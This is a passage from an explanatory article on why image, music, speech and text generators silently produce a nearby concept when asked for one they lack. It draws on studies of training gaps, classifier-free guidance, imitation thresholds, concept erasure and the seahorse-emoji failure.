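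Mehta and colleagues also give examples of what users get, but don't report how often each occurs. An attempt at an Indian raga, a framework that governs which notes a melody uses and how it moves between them, "may sound like a Western pop melody played on a sitar". Suno may round the notes of a maqam, the Middle Eastern counterpart, to the nearest Western ones. The researchers recommend that systems warn users about underrepresented genres (disclosure) and avoid generating unrepresented ones (abstention).

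The same gaps affect the models that measure the music. PANNs, one of the embedding models used for GlobalDISCO, was trained on a collection in which about 68% of clips contain a guitar, piano or drums, while fewer than 3% contain a sitar, tabla, accordion or bagpipes. An embedding model trained on so little tabla music may not separate a good ghazal from a pop song with tabla samples, in which case the distances would understate the substitution. They could also overstate it, for example if old recordings of a genre differ from the clean generated ones mainly in sound quality.

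Training a generator on the missing music tests more directly whether data is the cause. Mehta, Chauhan and Choudhury (2025), in *Exploring Adapter Design Tradeoffs for Low Resource Music Generation*, trained small add-on modules called adapters for two open generators, MusicGen and Mustango, leaving the original models unchanged. They used about 209 hours of Hindustani classical music and 157 hours of Turkish makam. With adapters in MusicGen's final layers, the output gained ornaments and microtonal phrasing and stayed coherent. With adapters in the middle layers, it often broke down into beeps or static, even for prompts the original model handled well. A few hundred hours of music can apparently supply part of a missing style, but only if the new training preserves the model's existing abilities.

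### When notation or labels leave the concept out

More training does not always help, because the format itself may have no way to express the concept. Many research systems write notes rather than sound; *Missing Melodies* puts the share at 51% of the papers it surveyed. MIDI, a common format for this, gives each note a whole number $n$, which stands for the frequency

$$f(n) = 440 \cdot 2^{(n-69)/12} \text{ Hz}$$

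In MIDI, note number 63 is E-flat and 64 is E. Some maqamat use a note roughly halfway between them, which would need the number 63.5. MIDI has a separate command for bending a note's pitch, but a model that learns only the note numbers must replace the requested note with one of these two Western notes.

In *Exploring LLMs for South Asian Music Understanding and Generation*, Kader, Sazzad and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write songs in the Bengali traditions of Rabindranath Tagore and Kazi Nazrul Islam, using ABC notation, a plain-text format for music. Three annotators with formal musical training judged 20 pieces from each of nine models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model overall, wrote recognizable South Asian classical music 95% of the time but matched the requested tradition only 40% of the time. For most models, the majority of pieces belonged to neither tradition.

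This is the same kind of near miss as a picture of the wrong species of fish. Gemini 2.5 Pro also answered 90.8% of questions about the theory of this music correctly, so it could often state rules that it did not follow when composing. However, all 180 pieces came from models, so we can't tell how often the annotators would have recognized real songs in ABC form. Kader and colleagues acknowledge that ABC cannot represent the continuous glides between notes that help define these styles, so even a perfect composer might have scored well below 100%.

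Systems that output sound directly do not face this limit, since a recording can contain any pitch. They still depend on labels. Mehta, Chauhan and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Heard?*, point out that datasets often file very different traditions under "world" or "ethnic" and rarely record a track's region. Suppose that a dataset contains Gnawa music from Morocco and Japanese taiko drumming, both labeled only "world". A model can then learn only the mixture

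$$p(x|\text{world}) = \sum_g p(g|\text{world})\, p(x|g)$$

where $g$ runs over all the genres behind the label. It may be able to produce passable Gnawa music, but no prompt reliably asks for it. The word "Gnawa" never appeared in training, and "world" could return anything in the mixture. The same thing happened to the image generators that could draw a dog but did not connect it to the Japanese word for one.

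### Sound effects

The evidence for sound effects consists of four examples. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Precise Video-to-Audio Generation with Cross-Modal Alignment in Latent Space*, introduce Flowley, which generates a soundtrack for a silent video. They trained it on VGGSound, a collection of about 200,000 short clips, and compared it with Movie Gen Audio, a much larger system from Meta. The scores come from ImageBind, a model that embeds sound and video in a shared space, and measure how well the two match.

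| Subject | Training clips for Flowley | Flowley | Movie Gen Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 2,508 | 48.8 | 39.4 |
| Swimming | 516 | 52.6 | 31.7 |
| Mashed potatoes | 0 | 15.9 | 31.3 |
| Rocket engine | 0 | 32.2 | 40.6 |

In these examples, Flowley wins on the subjects it saw in training and loses on the others. Tran and colleagues picked the examples because the scores differed so clearly, and the researchers don't describe what Flowley produced for the potatoes. The rocket may not be a failure, since its score of 32.2 is well above Flowley's average of 23.7 on the same benchmark. This may be because a rocket sounds like the engines and fires in Flowley's training data.

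Wrong captions in the training data could also cause substitution. When Tran and colleagues reproduced an earlier method for captioning sounds automatically, its audio model often confused the rumble of a car engine with a lion's roar. A generator trained on such captions could learn to produce a car when someone asks for a lion, even if the data included many recordings of lions. Tran and colleagues did not test this.

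### Accents

In speech synthesis, a user can request an accent by choosing a labeled voice or by supplying a recording to clone. Michel, Kaur and colleagues (2025), in *It's not a representation of me*, tested both methods on two commercial services, Speechify and ElevenLabs. They first played 58 ready-made voices to 250 listeners, who had to pick which of five accents they heard. The listeners did not know that they were hearing only voices labeled with their own accent. The table shows how often their choice matched the label.

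| Label | Speechify | ElevenLabs |
|---|---|---|
| American | 98% | 100% |
| British | 90% | 82% |
| Australian | 81% | 0% |
| African | 78% | 10% |
| Indian | 67% | 12% |

When listeners disagreed with an Australian, African or Indian label, they mostly heard an American or British accent. Ratings of voice quality did not differ significantly between accents, so the substitutes sounded about as good as the correctly labelled voices. This is a clear case of silent substitution, because the service supplied voices with a different accent from the one on the label.

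It is less clear that the model behind the service lacked the accents. In a separate test, a new group of listeners compared clones with recordings of real speakers and rated how accurately the clones reproduced the accent. ElevenLabs averaged 78.5%, with little variation between accents, so the fault may lie in how the ready-made voices were chosen or labeled. Michel and colleagues also interviewed 26 people about clones of their own voices. Eight felt that Speechify had neutralized their accent and five that it had given them the wrong one, while six found that ElevenLabs exaggerated theirs. These findings all concern services from 2024.

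More recent work on Mandarin indirectly supports the same conclusion. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech*, cloned 20 speakers with heavy regional accents and 20 with standard accents, using ElevenLabs, MiniMax and AnyVoice. The 67 listeners heard less similarity between clone and original for accented speakers than for standard ones. They also found clones easier to understand than the originals, with a larger gain for accented speakers. Cloning that shifts regional accents towards the standard would explain both results.

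But nobody rated the accents, and the two groups of recordings came from different collections. The accented speech appears to come from conversations, whereas the standard speech comes from a corpus made for speech synthesis. A clone that reads a transcript clearly would be easier to understand than casual conversation, whether or not it kept the accent.

Other systems have the opposite problem and reproduce accents too readily. Yang and Hansen (2026), in *Activation Steering for Accent-Neutralized Zero-Shot Text-To-Speech*, note that such models can copy a speaker's accent along with the voice, and they alter the model's internal activations to remove it. Cho and Lee (2026), in *Accent Analogy Guidance*, report that when a cloned voice speaks another language, the accent of the original recording leaks into the new speech. Voice cloning therefore does not always erase regional accents.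 The result probably depends on how strongly a system follows the recording rather than the typical pronunciation it has learned.

### Unfamiliar names

When a speech generator misreads a name, it can say a different name instead. The Japanese surname 東海林, for example, can be read Shōji or Tōkairin. Older speech systems converted text to sounds with a separate module that developers could correct word by word. According to *SpeechSplice* (Kurihara, Ukita and colleagues, 2026), most systems built on language models have dropped this module, and they often misread names, numbers and specialist terms.

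How often speech generators misread text depends heavily on the test. *CN-NewsTTS Bench* (Luo, 2026) tested seven commercial systems on Chinese news text with sports scores, units, abbreviations and mixed-script names. The best system read 87.9% of 992 such items correctly, and several read less than 60% correctly. Many of these errors concern conventions for reading symbols aloud, so they do not show that the model lacked a word. *SP-MCQA* (2025) found that even when leading models had good word-by-word accuracy, they still made mistakes in the words that matter most, such as names, numbers and abbreviations.

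*SonoEdit* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) attributes invented pronunciations of rare names to sparse training data. Its dataset contains 300 difficult names in six languages, but it includes only names that the baseline model got wrong more than 80% of the time, so it cannot show how common the problem is.

Hindi and Tamil text-to-speech systems provide stronger evidence for the role of training data. *Enhancing Out-of-Vocabulary Performance of Indian TTS Systems for Practical Applications* (2024) found that models performed clearly worse on words missing from their training data. The models slurred the run of vowels in abbreviations such as IAEA, and only 12 of 100,000 words in the Tamil training text had such runs. Performance on unseen words improved after amateur voice artists recorded extra material.

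A model may also be able to say a name correctly but fail to connect the sound to the spelling. Kurihara and colleagues tested this with T5Gemma-TTS, which encodes text with one component and turns the encoding into speech with another. Without retraining the system, they took 50 Japanese sentences it had misread and replaced the encoding of the misread word with the encoding of a spelling that made the intended reading explicit. Native listeners nearly always chose the altered version as the one with the correct reading. The system could already produce the right sounds for these words, and a user who noticed the error could probably have fixed it by respelling the word.

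## Why does a generator produce something nearby and not an error?

A database returns an error for a missing entry because a programmer wrote a check for that case. An image generator has no list of known concepts to check a request against, so it returns a picture anyway. The picture is often close to the request, showing the wrong species of fish, for example, rather than a gray smear. This closeness depends on what training rewards, where the text encoder places an unfamiliar word, and what the sampler does with that position.

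### Training has no target for "unknown"

A diffusion model learns to estimate the noise in a spoiled image $x_t$ with the help of its caption $c$. In the standard recipe, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, set out, training penalizes the squared difference between the network's estimate, $e(x_t, c)$, and the true noise, $\varepsilon$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert e(x_t, c) - \varepsilon \rVert^2\right]$$

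Every target in this formula comes from a real image, and none indicates that the caption names something unfamiliar. The estimate with the lowest penalty is the average noise given the noisy image and the caption, $\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon \mid x_t, c]$, so training pulls the network towards images that go with the caption.

A caption that never occurs in the training data doesn't affect the loss, which would be the same whether the network responded to that caption with a sharp portrait or a gray smear. The response is a by-product of what the network learned from other captions. Prompts with similar encodings usually lead to similar estimates, so the network tends to treat a new prompt as a variation on the ones it was trained on.

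The empty prompt is the closest thing in training to an uninformative request. Ho and Salimans replace the caption with a blank in a random share of the examples, so that the same network also learns to remove noise without a caption. The correct result is still an image, drawn from the whole range of the training data. The model is therefore trained many times to produce an image when the prompt contains no information, and it is never trained to return nothing.

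Generators that predict tokens can also lack a way to report a missing concept. At each step, MusicGen's token probabilities must add up to one, and every token encodes sound, so no probability is left for an error. Language models can at least output "I don't know", although their training may also reward guessing.

### Where an unfamiliar word lands

The text encoder first cuts the prompt into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually have their own entry, but the encoder has to build a made-up word like "Greagoft" from shorter pieces, perhaps "gre", "ago" and "ft". Each piece has a vector that the encoder learned from other words. The encoder combines these vectors into a position for the whole prompt, and it has no special position for words that were not in its training data.

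Stable Diffusion's portraits of the actor Thandiwe Newton are a good example. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) studied how many training images the model needs to reproduce a face or an art style. They found only 172 images of Newton under that name, fewer than the model needed for most celebrities. Yet its portraits resembled her fairly well, with a similarity score of 0.26, while celebrities with similar counts scored 0.01 and 0.04. This was because another 12,177 images used the older spelling, "Thandie Newton". The encoder placed the two spellings very close together (a cosine similarity of 0.96), so the model could use what it had learned from images with the common spelling when prompted with the rare one.

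Here the neighboring name happened to belong to the same person. If two different people had names this similar, the model would probably produce a convincing picture of the more famous one.

Words that are close in the encoder also need not be close in meaning, because closeness there reflects spelling and the contexts in which words appear in the training text. This may be why the smaller DALL-E models that Saxon and Wang tested drew green landscapes for the Japanese word for "airplane". An encoder trained on little Japanese text has no good basis for placing that word near other words for aircraft.

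Many newer generators, such as Qwen-Image-2.0, encode prompts with a full language model. That model may have been trained on text about Myaku-Myaku and represent the name as similar to other mascots. But if the image-generating component hasn't learned what Myaku-Myaku looks like, the more accurate encoding only leads it to draw something more closely related, such as another mascot. These systems will probably make more plausible substitutions, but not necessarily fewer.

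### What guidance adds

The sampler now has a position to work from, but most diffusion systems don't use the resulting estimate as it is. They apply guidance, which exaggerates the difference the prompt makes. At each step the network estimates the noise twice, with the prompt and without it, and the sampler combines the two:

$$\hat{e} = e(x, \text{none}) + w\,[e(x, c) - e(x, \text{none})]$$

*Probability-Flow Distillation* (2026) gives the formula in this form. Setting $w = 1$ switches guidance off, and higher values strengthen the prompt. (Ho and Salimans write it differently, so their $w$ is one lower.)

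If the network barely responds to the prompt, $e(x,c)$ is close to $e(x,\text{none})$ and the bracket is close to zero. Unless $w$ is large enough to magnify the small remainder, $\hat{e}$ is then roughly the estimate for an empty prompt, and the result drifts towards a default. *No Training, No Problem* (2024) relies on much the same effect. It replaces the empty prompt with a condition unrelated to the image, such as random noise, and argues that the network's estimate then approximates the one it would make with no prompt.

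This fits Midjourney's default images, many of which recurred only when the starting noise was the same. Without an effective prompt, only the noise is left to determine the picture. The explanation is probably incomplete, though. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, note that models produce much worse images without a prompt than with one, whereas Midjourney's defaults are polished portraits.

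Now suppose instead that the encoder puts the unknown prompt $c$ very close to a known prompt $k$. Then $e(x,c) \approx e(x,k)$, and the formula becomes

$$\hat{e} \approx e(x, \text{none}) + w\,[e(x, k) - e(x, \text{none})]$$

This is exactly what the sampler would compute if the user had asked for $k$. Guidance strengthens the neighbor just as it would a correct answer, so the substitute comes out equally sharp and typical.

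### A worked example

Most unfamiliar prompts probably fall somewhere between several known concepts. In that case guidance also affects which one the user sees. According to *Probability-Flow Distillation*, the formula replaces the model's distribution with a "tilted" one:

$$\tilde{p}(x|c) \propto p(x|c)\left(\frac{p(x|c)}{p(x)}\right)^{w-1}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the distribution without a prompt. An image gains probability if the prompt makes it more likely than it would otherwise be.

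Imagine a user who asks for a kodkod, a small wild cat from Chile and Argentina, and a generator that has never learned the word. Its position in the encoder implies an ocelot with weight 0.7, a lynx with 0.2 and a leopard with 0.1. If the three are equally common without a prompt, $p(x)$ is the same for all of them and cancels out, which leaves each weight raised to the power $w$. With $w = 3$:

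| Known concept | Weight | Cubed | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ocelot | 0.7 | 0.343 | 97.4% |
| Lynx | 0.2 | 0.008 | 2.3% |
| Leopard | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.3% |

Without guidance, a user who generated ten pictures would get about seven ocelots, two lynxes and a leopard, a strong hint that the generator lacks the concept of a kodkod. With guidance, all ten would be ocelots about 77% of the time, so the user would usually not see the disagreement that could have alerted them. Stronger guidance makes this problem worse. At $w = 7.5$, a common choice for Stable Diffusion, the ocelot's share is above 99.9%.

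The assumption that the three concepts are equally common matters a lot. Suppose the leading candidate is a domestic cat, and that without a prompt, domestic cats make up 80% of cat pictures and lynxes and leopards 10% each. The prompt's weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 then make a domestic cat slightly less likely than usual and a lynx twice as likely. At $w = 3$, the shares are 37% for the domestic cat, 56% for the lynx and 7% for the leopard. So guidance does not favor common concepts as such. If substitutes are usually more common than the thing requested, the likelier reason is that the network and its encoder learned common concepts better.

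### How closely real samplers follow the formula

In practice, guided sampling only approximates the tilted distribution of finished images, because the sampler applies guidance to noisy images, one step at a time. *What does guidance do?* (2024) explains that adding noise to the tilted distribution gives a different distribution from the one guidance uses. *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) covers the case closest to the kodkod, where the model chooses among separate options rather than continuous pixel values. In its numerical example, the samples did not follow the tilted distribution at any guidance strength, and several options kept some of their probability even with extremely strong guidance.

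Pfrommer and colleagues solved a simplified case exactly. In their model, the images that fit a prompt form several clusters at the same distance from a center, and the images without a prompt form a single cluster around that center. Guidance pushes the clusters further out. It also skews the samples, up to a limit, towards the image the sampler would produce if the starting noise were zero.

Their solution shows how far off the cubing can be. Take two well-separated clusters on a line, with weights 0.7 and 0.3. It follows from their equations that the larger cluster's share becomes

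$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{w}\;\Phi^{-1}(0.7)\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $w = 3$ this is about 82%, whereas cubing and renormalizing gives 93%. The leader still gains, but less than the idealized formula predicts. In tests on large image models, Pfrommer and colleagues found both the exaggerated features and a limited collapse towards the zero-noise image.

The timing of guidance also matters. Jin, Shi and Gu (2025), in *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models*, divide sampling into three stages. Early on, when the image is mostly noise, guidance pulls it towards a weighted average of everything the prompt could mean, which lies nearest to the dominant option. Next, the image settles on one option. Guidance does not block the weaker options at this stage, but few images can still reach them. In the last stage, guidance makes images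 of the same option more alike. Consistent with this account, experiments on real models found that strong early guidance reduced overall variety, while strong late guidance mainly reduced variation in fine detail. For the kodkod, this would mean that the model settles on an ocelot early in sampling, before details such as fur appear.

All of this theory concerns prompts or classes the model has learned. Applying it to unknown concepts is an inference, but a fairly safe one, because the sampler does the same arithmetic in both cases.

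### Too few examples

Models lack concepts for different reasons, the simplest being that the training data contains too few pictures of them. Verma and colleagues tried to find out how many are enough. Ideally, they would have trained a series of models on different numbers of pictures of the same person, but they estimate that this could cost $10 million for a single concept, so they compared different people within one existing model.

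They put together four sets of 400 concepts each: celebrities, politicians, classical artists and modern artists. To estimate how many training images showed a person, they searched the captions for the name and retrieved up to 100,000 of the images whose captions included it. They then used a face-recognition model to compare these images with up to ten reference photographs, and multiplied the share that matched by the total number of captions with the name. This check was necessary because, on average, only 60% of the images whose captions mentioned a concept showed it. For artists, they used a model that recognizes style instead of faces.

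The researchers then generated 1,000 images per concept and measured how closely these resembled the training images. They sorted the concepts by count and used a standard statistical method to find the point where the average resemblance jumps, which they call the imitation threshold.

| Model | Celebrities | Politicians | Classical artists | Modern artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 | 364 | 234 | 112 | 198 |
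| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 527 | 369 | 185 | 241 |

Verma and colleagues summarize this as 200 to 600 images, although the lowest figure is 112. For celebrities in the older models, 364 images is about one in six million of the images in the data. Below the threshold, resemblance to the real person was close to zero. The prompts asked for close-up portraits, so users would presumably get a portrait of a stranger under a real person's name.

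The method rests on three assumptions:

- Concepts of the same kind are equally hard to learn.
- Nothing else that affects the resemblance varies along with the number of images.
- Every image of a concept contributes equally to learning it.

The researchers tested the first assumption and report that it held, but their own results count against the third. Cacee Cobb appears in 706 training images, well above the threshold, but she is alone in only six of them, and Stable Diffusion's portraits of her don't look much like her. Politicians have about twice as many solo pictures as celebrities, and the researchers suggest this is why the threshold for politicians is lower. A model may therefore learn a face better from a few hundred clear portraits than from thousands of group photographs.

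The word "threshold" may also suggest too sharp a line. The statistical method is designed to detect a jump and could detect one even if the resemblance rose gradually. In the published results, the resemblance keeps rising after the threshold. To check the threshold, 15 people rated generated pictures of 40 celebrities, half of them above it. Their judgments agreed with the threshold 82.5% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. So the count is informative, but it isn't conclusive for any individual case.

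Verma and colleagues attribute the higher thresholds of Stable Diffusion 2.1 to its different text encoder. That would fit the mechanism well, but the evidence is weak. Versions 1.1 to 1.5, which share an encoder, have almost the same thresholds, but they also share their training data. Version 2.1 was trained on a larger collection, so the data could equally be the reason. All of these models date from 2022, and the study covers only faces and art styles. It doesn't show that a current model needs the same number of pictures, or that a mascot or a bird is as easy to learn as a painter's style.

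### In the data but missing from the output

Some models fail to draw things that their training data appears to contain. In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) looked for such gaps without choosing in advance which concepts to test. They took 10,000 captioned images from LAION-5B, a huge public collection, and had four models (Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky) generate a new image from each caption. All four were trained on LAION-5B or collections derived from it.

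To compare the real and generated images, the researchers used a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a network that breaks down the internal description of an image into a few active features from a long list, in this case 32,000. A feature might respond to palm trees or to the texture of wood. If $\xi_k$ is the strength of feature $k$ in an image, the score for that concept is

$$\delta(k) = \sigma\left(\text{average } \xi_k \text{ in generated images} - \text{average } \xi_k \text{ in real images}\right)$$

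where $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 means that the concept is equally strong in both sets. Bohacek and colleagues call a concept *suppressed* below 0.1 and *exaggerated* above 0.9.

All four models leaned towards suppressing concepts, but often different ones. The scores of the two Stable Diffusion versions correlated strongly (0.82), while those of Stable Diffusion 1.5 correlated only moderately with PixArt's (0.41) and Kandinsky's (0.46). All four failed to reproduce plain white areas on documents. Exaggerated concepts included wooden backgrounds, palm trees and dark shadows under animals. The study did not test whether these common elements were filling in for the suppressed ones.

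The clearest case is the bird feeder, which the method flagged as suppressed in Kandinsky but not in Stable Diffusion 1.5. To test this, Bohacek and colleagues asked ChatGPT for 50 prompts about bird feeders, generated five images from each, and inspected them all. Stable Diffusion 1.5 could draw a bird feeder. Kandinsky sometimes drew part of one, such as a holder or a string, but generally not a complete feeder. Kandinsky could draw shiny DVDs, but Stable Diffusion 1.5 generally could not, though it sometimes produced a round hole.

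The follow-up test is more convincing than the score. Web captions leave out much of what a picture shows, so a concept can look suppressed because nobody asked the model to draw it. The bird-feeder prompts rule this out, since they all name the object. The score is also less reliable for rare concepts. Feature strengths cannot be negative, so a concept that is already very weak in the real images cannot be much weaker in the generated ones, and a sample of 10,000 may include very few examples of it.

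Even so, the researchers found that rarer concepts generally had larger discrepancies, so it is hard to tell suppression from a shortage of examples. They did not count the bird feeders in each model's training data, and the four models may have learned from different parts of LAION-5B. Kandinsky may have seen too few bird feeders, or it may have seen plenty and failed to learn them for some other reason. Another model learned them from a related collection, which suggests that they aren't inherently hard to learn. The models date from 2022 and 2023, so current versions may have no trouble with bird feeders.

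### Displaced by a usual companion

A model can replace an object in a request even when it has learned every word. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2024) prompted several image generators with "a tea cup of iced coke", and Midjourney, DALL·E 3 and SDXL all drew a glass of coke. Pictures of iced coke usually include a glass. This is a missing concept only in a loose sense, because the models can draw a tea cup on its own and fail only when the prompt also asks for iced coke.

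Zhao and colleagues collected such cases. They started with 50 pairs of concepts found by hand and used GPT-3.5 to suggest more, which gave them 499. For each pair they generated 20 images from five prompts. In 272 pairs, none of the images was correct. The researchers attributed 173 of these to an unmentioned third object or setting, like the glass, and the rest to more ordinary mix-ups between the two concepts.

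The study used 173 pairs chosen because SDXL had failed on all of them, so it cannot show how common the problem is in everyday requests. It does show that the failures persist for a given pair, since generating another image or rewording the prompt rarely helped. The study tested the models available in October 2023.

In *Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts*, a paper from the 2026 CVPR conference on computer vision, Huberman, Patashnik and colleagues looked for the cause inside somewhat newer models. When they asked for a butterfly in a beehive, the butterfly often ended up on a flower. They call this a contextual contradiction because the model associates butterflies with flowers, and a flower doesn't fit in a hive. A butterfly can sit in a hive, so the request conflicts only with the associations the model has learned.

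The researchers examined attention maps, which show how strongly each word influences each part of the image. With the prompt "a woman writing with a dart", both "writing" and "dart" affected the area around the hand, but "writing" had much more influence there, and the woman held a pen. Words also added things usually associated with them, even when nothing in the prompt conflicted. In "a howling wolf", "howling" influenced the wolf's mouth and also a moon that was not in the prompt.

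Timing makes the problem worse, because the sampler fixes the layout in the first few steps and cannot revise it later. When Huberman and colleagues asked for a howling wolf and a flying bat at midday, the early steps had already produced a night scene with a moon, so the request for midday had no effect. They avoided this by starting with a prompt for a dog and a bird at midday, which go together easily, and switching to the wolf and the bat once the daytime layout was in place. Zhao and colleagues used a similar method for the coke, giving SDXL only the tea cup for the first steps and the full prompt after that.

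GPT-4o, acting as the judge model, rated how well images matched their prompts on a scale from 20 to 100:

| Test set | FLUX.1-dev | With staged prompts | Stable Diffusion 3 | With staged prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 unusual scenes | 78.9 | 85.1 | 82.6 | 85.9 |
| The 100 hardest of these | 44.3 | 62.1 | 55.7 | 64.4 |
| 40 contradictory prompts | 57.2 | 66.2 | 57.5 | 65.3 |

The models drew more of these scenes from staged prompts than from a single prompt. Staging leaves the weights unchanged, so at least part of the original failure was not due to missing knowledge. The remaining failures included exact counts and unusual orientations, such as a glove with six fingers or an upside-down bouquet. Better timing cannot fix these if the model can't draw them at all.

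FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3 both date from 2024. Newer systems that plan a picture with a language model before drawing it may avoid some of these failures, but neither study tested one.

### Removed on purpose

Sometimes the substitution is deliberate. Developers may want a model to stop drawing a copyrighted character, a living artist's style or a particular person. Retraining from scratch without those images would be very expensive, so researchers have developed *concept erasure*, which adjusts a finished model. In many of these methods, the developer picks an *anchor concept* and trains the model further so that it draws the anchor whenever a prompt names the unwanted concept, called the target. *SELECT* (2025) describes erasure in general as redirecting a target towards an anchor while leaving other concepts alone.

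Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, put the central question plainly: "what should be generated instead?" Their answer was something broader or similar. Grumpy Cat, a cat famous from internet memes, becomes an ordinary cat, and a Van Gogh becomes a painting in no particular style. They generated 1,000 images from 200 prompts about cats, replaced "cat" with "Grumpy Cat" in the prompts, and trained the model to reduce

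$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert e(x_t, \text{cat}) - \hat{e}(x_t, \text{Grumpy Cat}) \rVert\right]$$

where $\hat{e}$ here means the estimate of the model in training. When the difference reaches zero, a request for Grumpy Cat has exactly the same effect as a request for a cat. This is the same condition as $e(x,c) \approx e(x,k)$ for a prompt that happens to land on a neighbor, except that a developer has chosen the neighbor. Training took about five minutes per concept.

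Kumari and colleagues also tried pairing prompts for Grumpy Cat with pictures of other cats and training on those pairs in the usual way. This worked too, though less well, which suggests that wrong captions could accidentally have a similar effect. Verma and colleagues checked images whose captions named a person or an artist and found that about 40% did not show that person or style. A model trained mostly on such mismatched pairs would learn to produce the wrong person or style.

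The anchor determines how noticeable the substitution is. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) has a language model choose the immediate parent category if there is a clear one, and requires an anchor that the generator can draw clearly. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues, 2026) leaves the choice to the user because no single answer is right. "Barack Obama" could become "person", "African American" or "U.S. president". The experiments in that paper also erase the MacBook. If its anchor were "laptop", a user who asked for a MacBook might not notice getting a plain laptop, but a user who asked for Obama would certainly notice getting an unknown man.

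To erase a concept from a model, Chatthee and colleagues push its internal representation away from its original position while requiring it to keep at least 40% of its original similarity to the anchor. The model should then be unable to generate Obama's face but still able to generate a person. They apply both constraints mainly to the layers that feed the text into the image, which fits the idea that the position of the prompt's representation largely determines what appears. Sparing similar concepts is hard. Erasing Obama can also damage pictures of Will Smith, because the model represents the two in similar ways. Most of their experiments use Stable Diffusion 1.4, from 2022, though they also show that the method works on the newer FLUX.

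According to Chatthee and colleagues, some methods have no anchor and only push the model away from the target, and one of these can leave a picture that is visibly degraded but still shows the concept. By their standards this is a failure, because they want the target gone and the picture intact. They test whether a classifier still recognizes the target and whether the model's other images have changed. Kumari and colleagues measure success in much the same way. Neither study measures whether the user learns of the substitution, so a model that silently draws an ordinary cat for every request for Grumpy Cat can get a perfect score.

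## Why can text models sometimes say they do not know?

Language models also make silent substitutions. When asked about an obscure novelist, a model may give a birthplace, a literary prize and three book titles that are typical of more familiar novelists but wrong for this one, much as an image generator might draw an ocelot when asked for a kodkod. But sometimes a language model answers that it doesn't recognize the name. Whether it does so depends on its internal representation of the name and on what its training rewarded.

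### The missing seahorse emoji

The best-known substitution in text involves the seahorse emoji. Unicode, the standard that gives every character and emoji a code, has no seahorse, and a formal proposal to add one failed in 2018. In 2025, several chatbots nevertheless insisted that the emoji existed. The heise article *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* describes GPT-5 stringing together horses, unicorns and sea animals and contradicting itself before it reached the right answer and suggested a combination of other emoji.

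Theia Vogel, an independent AI researcher, analyzed the failure on the blog vgel.me, starting with responses from GPT-5 Instant, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *The Model Has No Seahorse* (Spicker, 2026) reports that Vogel used the logit lens, which shows which tokens a model's intermediate layers already favor. In the late layers, the model's internal state amounted to "seahorse + emoji".

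The output layer then has to turn this state, $h$, into a token. Each token $i$ in the vocabulary has its own vector $u_i$, and the layer computes

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{h \cdot u_i}}{\sum_j e^{h \cdot u_j}}$$

Suppose the vectors have only three components, for "emoji", "sea" and "horse", and that $h = (2,\ 1,\ 0.6)$.

| Token | Vector | Score $h \cdot u_i$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish emoji | (1, 1, 0) | 3.0 | 52% |
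| Horse emoji | (1, 0, 1) | 2.6 | 35% |
| The word "seahorse" | (0, 1, 1) | 1.6 | 13% |

A seahorse emoji would have the vector (1, 1, 1) and the highest score, 3.6. Since it isn't in the vocabulary, the formula divides all the probability among the tokens that are, and the fish gets the largest share. Science Surf's *Is there a seahorse emoji?* quotes nearly the same explanation from Brian Huang, in which the result is also a fish.

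The last step follows from how output layers work, though "nearest token" is a simplification because many emoji take several tokens. The claim about the internal state needs more evidence, because a logit-lens reading only shows what a state resembles. That is weaker evidence than changing the state and watching the output change. Still, the explanation does predict the mixture of horses and sea animals.

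A model that had learned that no seahorse emoji exists could say so in ordinary words, so Spicker seems wrong to conclude that the model's knowledge of the world is correct and only the output fails. Vogel, quoted in duncan.dev's *LLMs and the seahorse emoji*, suggests that models may have picked up the belief that the emoji exists from the many people who share it, or may have inferred it from the other sea animals in Unicode. There are then two errors: a false belief makes the model attempt the emoji, and the output layer turns the attempt into a fish. Spicker also reports that no model correctly diagnosed the problem, but heise got correct answers from Gemini and Meta AI. Both systems knew of the blog post about the phenomenon, so they may have learned the answer from the publicity.

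A request for a seahorse emoji is impossible to fulfil because no such emoji exists, like the request to dry out a third pond in a picture with only one. But the output layer would do the same thing with a real emoji that the model had never learned.

GPT-5's string of corrections also depends on the model using the text it has already written as input for each new token, which a diffusion model does not do. Once GPT-5 has written the fish, "wait, no" becomes a likely continuation, and that correction reveals the substitution.

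### How a model registers an unfamiliar name

Declining to answer is more useful than correcting an answer afterward, but it requires some internal sign that the model lacks the answer. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such a sign in Gemma 2, a family of open language models from Google. They collected basketball players, movies, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and had the models complete statements about them. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest.

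They then used sparse autoencoders, the tool Bohacek and colleagues applied to images, to break down the model's internal state at the last token of each name. For every feature, they compared how often it was active:

$$s^{\text{unknown}} = f^{\text{unknown}} - f^{\text{known}}$$

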